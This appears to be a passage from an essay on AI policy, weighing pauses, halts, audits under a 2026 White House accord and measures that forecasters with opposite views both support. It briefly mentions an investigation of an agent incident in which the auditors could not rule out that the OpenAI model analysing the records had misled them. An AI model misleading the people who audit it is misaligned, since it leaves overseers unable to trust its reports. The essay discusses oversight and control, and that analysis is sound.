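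The case for a temporary pause depends on how much danger the pause removes, which depends on how productive safety research is and whether rivals stop too. The Team Human campaign, described in *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), wants an international agreement to slow AI down. An agreement that bound rivals would weaken the objection that a pause gives away a lead, but it would not reduce the income lost to the delay.

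**An indefinite halt.** Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence, according to the newsletter *AI #185*. Such a ban could leave existing AI in use, so the loss could be well below 14 percent at low growth. The loss could still be close to 91 percent if explosive growth requires more capable AI.

Whether a halt is worthwhile depends on how the risk compares with the cutoff. If the risk would always stay at 20 percent, the earlier cutoffs lead to opposite conclusions under the two growth pictures with logarithmic utility, but to the same conclusion with curvature 2. They never justify a permanent halt if researchers could eventually bring the risk below the cutoff.

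### What people with opposite forecasts both support

The test describes what a consistent person should conclude. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, provides some evidence of what people with very different forecasts actually conclude. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with three of the people who wrote "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The article grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where members of the group spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

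The five agree that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI behave as people intend. They support research on it, and they want other defences that would work even if it fails. They also want:

- AI companies to disclose their safety measures, with regular independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers.
- Governments to have enough technical staff to follow the industry and evaluate models.
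- AI to spread through the economy, partly because defenders can use it against cyberattacks.
- Safeguards against a secret burst of AI progress, including a flow of information about capabilities and incidents to the public.

These proposals largely match the first four rows of the table. Export controls, pauses and halts are not among the points of agreement.

The five also oppose giving current AI systems autonomous control over critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or government decisions. This rule is easy to accept at low growth, but at 30 percent growth, keeping people in charge could slow the economy considerably. "AI 2027" accepts that people might hand over important decisions later, once they have rigorous evidence that an AI is safe.

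Agreement among five people is modest evidence, and it partly reflects similar short-term forecasts. All five thought the world in early 2029 would probably still look much like it did in 2025. They also expected AI to work mostly as a tool, not running autonomously for long periods, until it could do nearly everything people can. The Hugging Face attack already fits that forecast poorly, since some of the agents had budgets large enough to run for many days. But the five say many of their proposals make sense in any possible future, which is a stronger claim than agreement about the next few years.

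They still disagree about most things beyond that. When they wrote the statement, the three "AI 2027" authors had median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything people can. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years. They think a shortage of real-world feedback would limit AI that improves itself, while the other three expect rapid gains.

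These forecasts lead to different safety priorities. Narayanan and Kapoor see alignment as helpful but put more trust in other means of control. "AI 2027" predicts that those means will fail against AI far more capable than people, which makes alignment essential. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that people can keep control of AI without drastic policy interventions. The two sides agree on a list of modest measures, but they still disagree about whether drastic ones are needed.

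### Audits under the White House accord

American companies have already promised some of these measures. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which now represents Elon Musk's AI business) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection. Companies are to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor assesses the controls, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

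The companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they will only "aim" to hold the board committee's first review by the January date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Trump has called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal duties.

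Hiring an auditor therefore commits a company only to starting an audit. The Hugging Face investigation suggests how much work might follow. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of AI computing to analyse some 1,300 records of agents' work. They could not run the main model, and the investigation covered only the period OpenAI had defined. They had so much material that they relied on one of OpenAI's models to analyse it, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

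METR believes that a full investigation into the causes of an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That might be quick enough if AI improved slowly. If AI improved fast enough to bring explosive growth, a company could replace a model before an auditor finished studying it. Audits would still be useful, but auditors would need continuous access instead of occasional visits.

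### Could these measures be too weak?

Measures that are acceptable in both pictures may be far too weak if explosive growth comes. Measures that cost little at every growth rate pass easily, but they may not remove much danger. Suppose that audits, reporting and research together remove a quarter of the danger. A 10 percent risk of catastrophe would fall to 7.6 percent, but the 75 percent risk in Gan's scenario would fall only to 65 percent. Reducing that 75 percent risk to 6 percent, the cutoff for 30 percent growth at curvature 2, would require removing about 95 percent of the danger.

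A government could also mistake popular measures for sufficient ones. If it treated the accord as a solution, it might delay laws it would badly need later.

Supporters reply that modest measures build the capacity to do more. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes proposals for managing automated AI research that would give governments more options as AI becomes more powerful. These include more transparency, better-informed governments and faster development of technology for verifying what AI developers are doing. Verification could make a large difference to an agreement with a rival. In Gan's main example, halving the cost of monitoring made the agreement last about a year longer. A government could develop verification technology now without committing to a pause.

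The proposal to extend the American lead to gain time for managing risks does not pass the growth-swap test as easily as some others on the list, because it could provoke a rival if growth were explosive.

The reply also depends on having enough time. Sarma and colleagues warn that if AI able to do most economically valuable work arrives within one to four years, much of the preparation they recommend could come too late. They consider this a reason to hurry rather than give up. That is convincing for measures that take months, such as reporting rules, but less so for building a large corps of experienced inspectors.

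Audit findings also have to reach the officials who would use them. Under the accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so they could find a serious danger without any official learning enough to act on it. Sending the same findings to government specialists would add little expense under either growth picture. If those specialists had also agreed in advance what to do once AI automated half of AI research, they could respond without first settling how fast the economy would grow.
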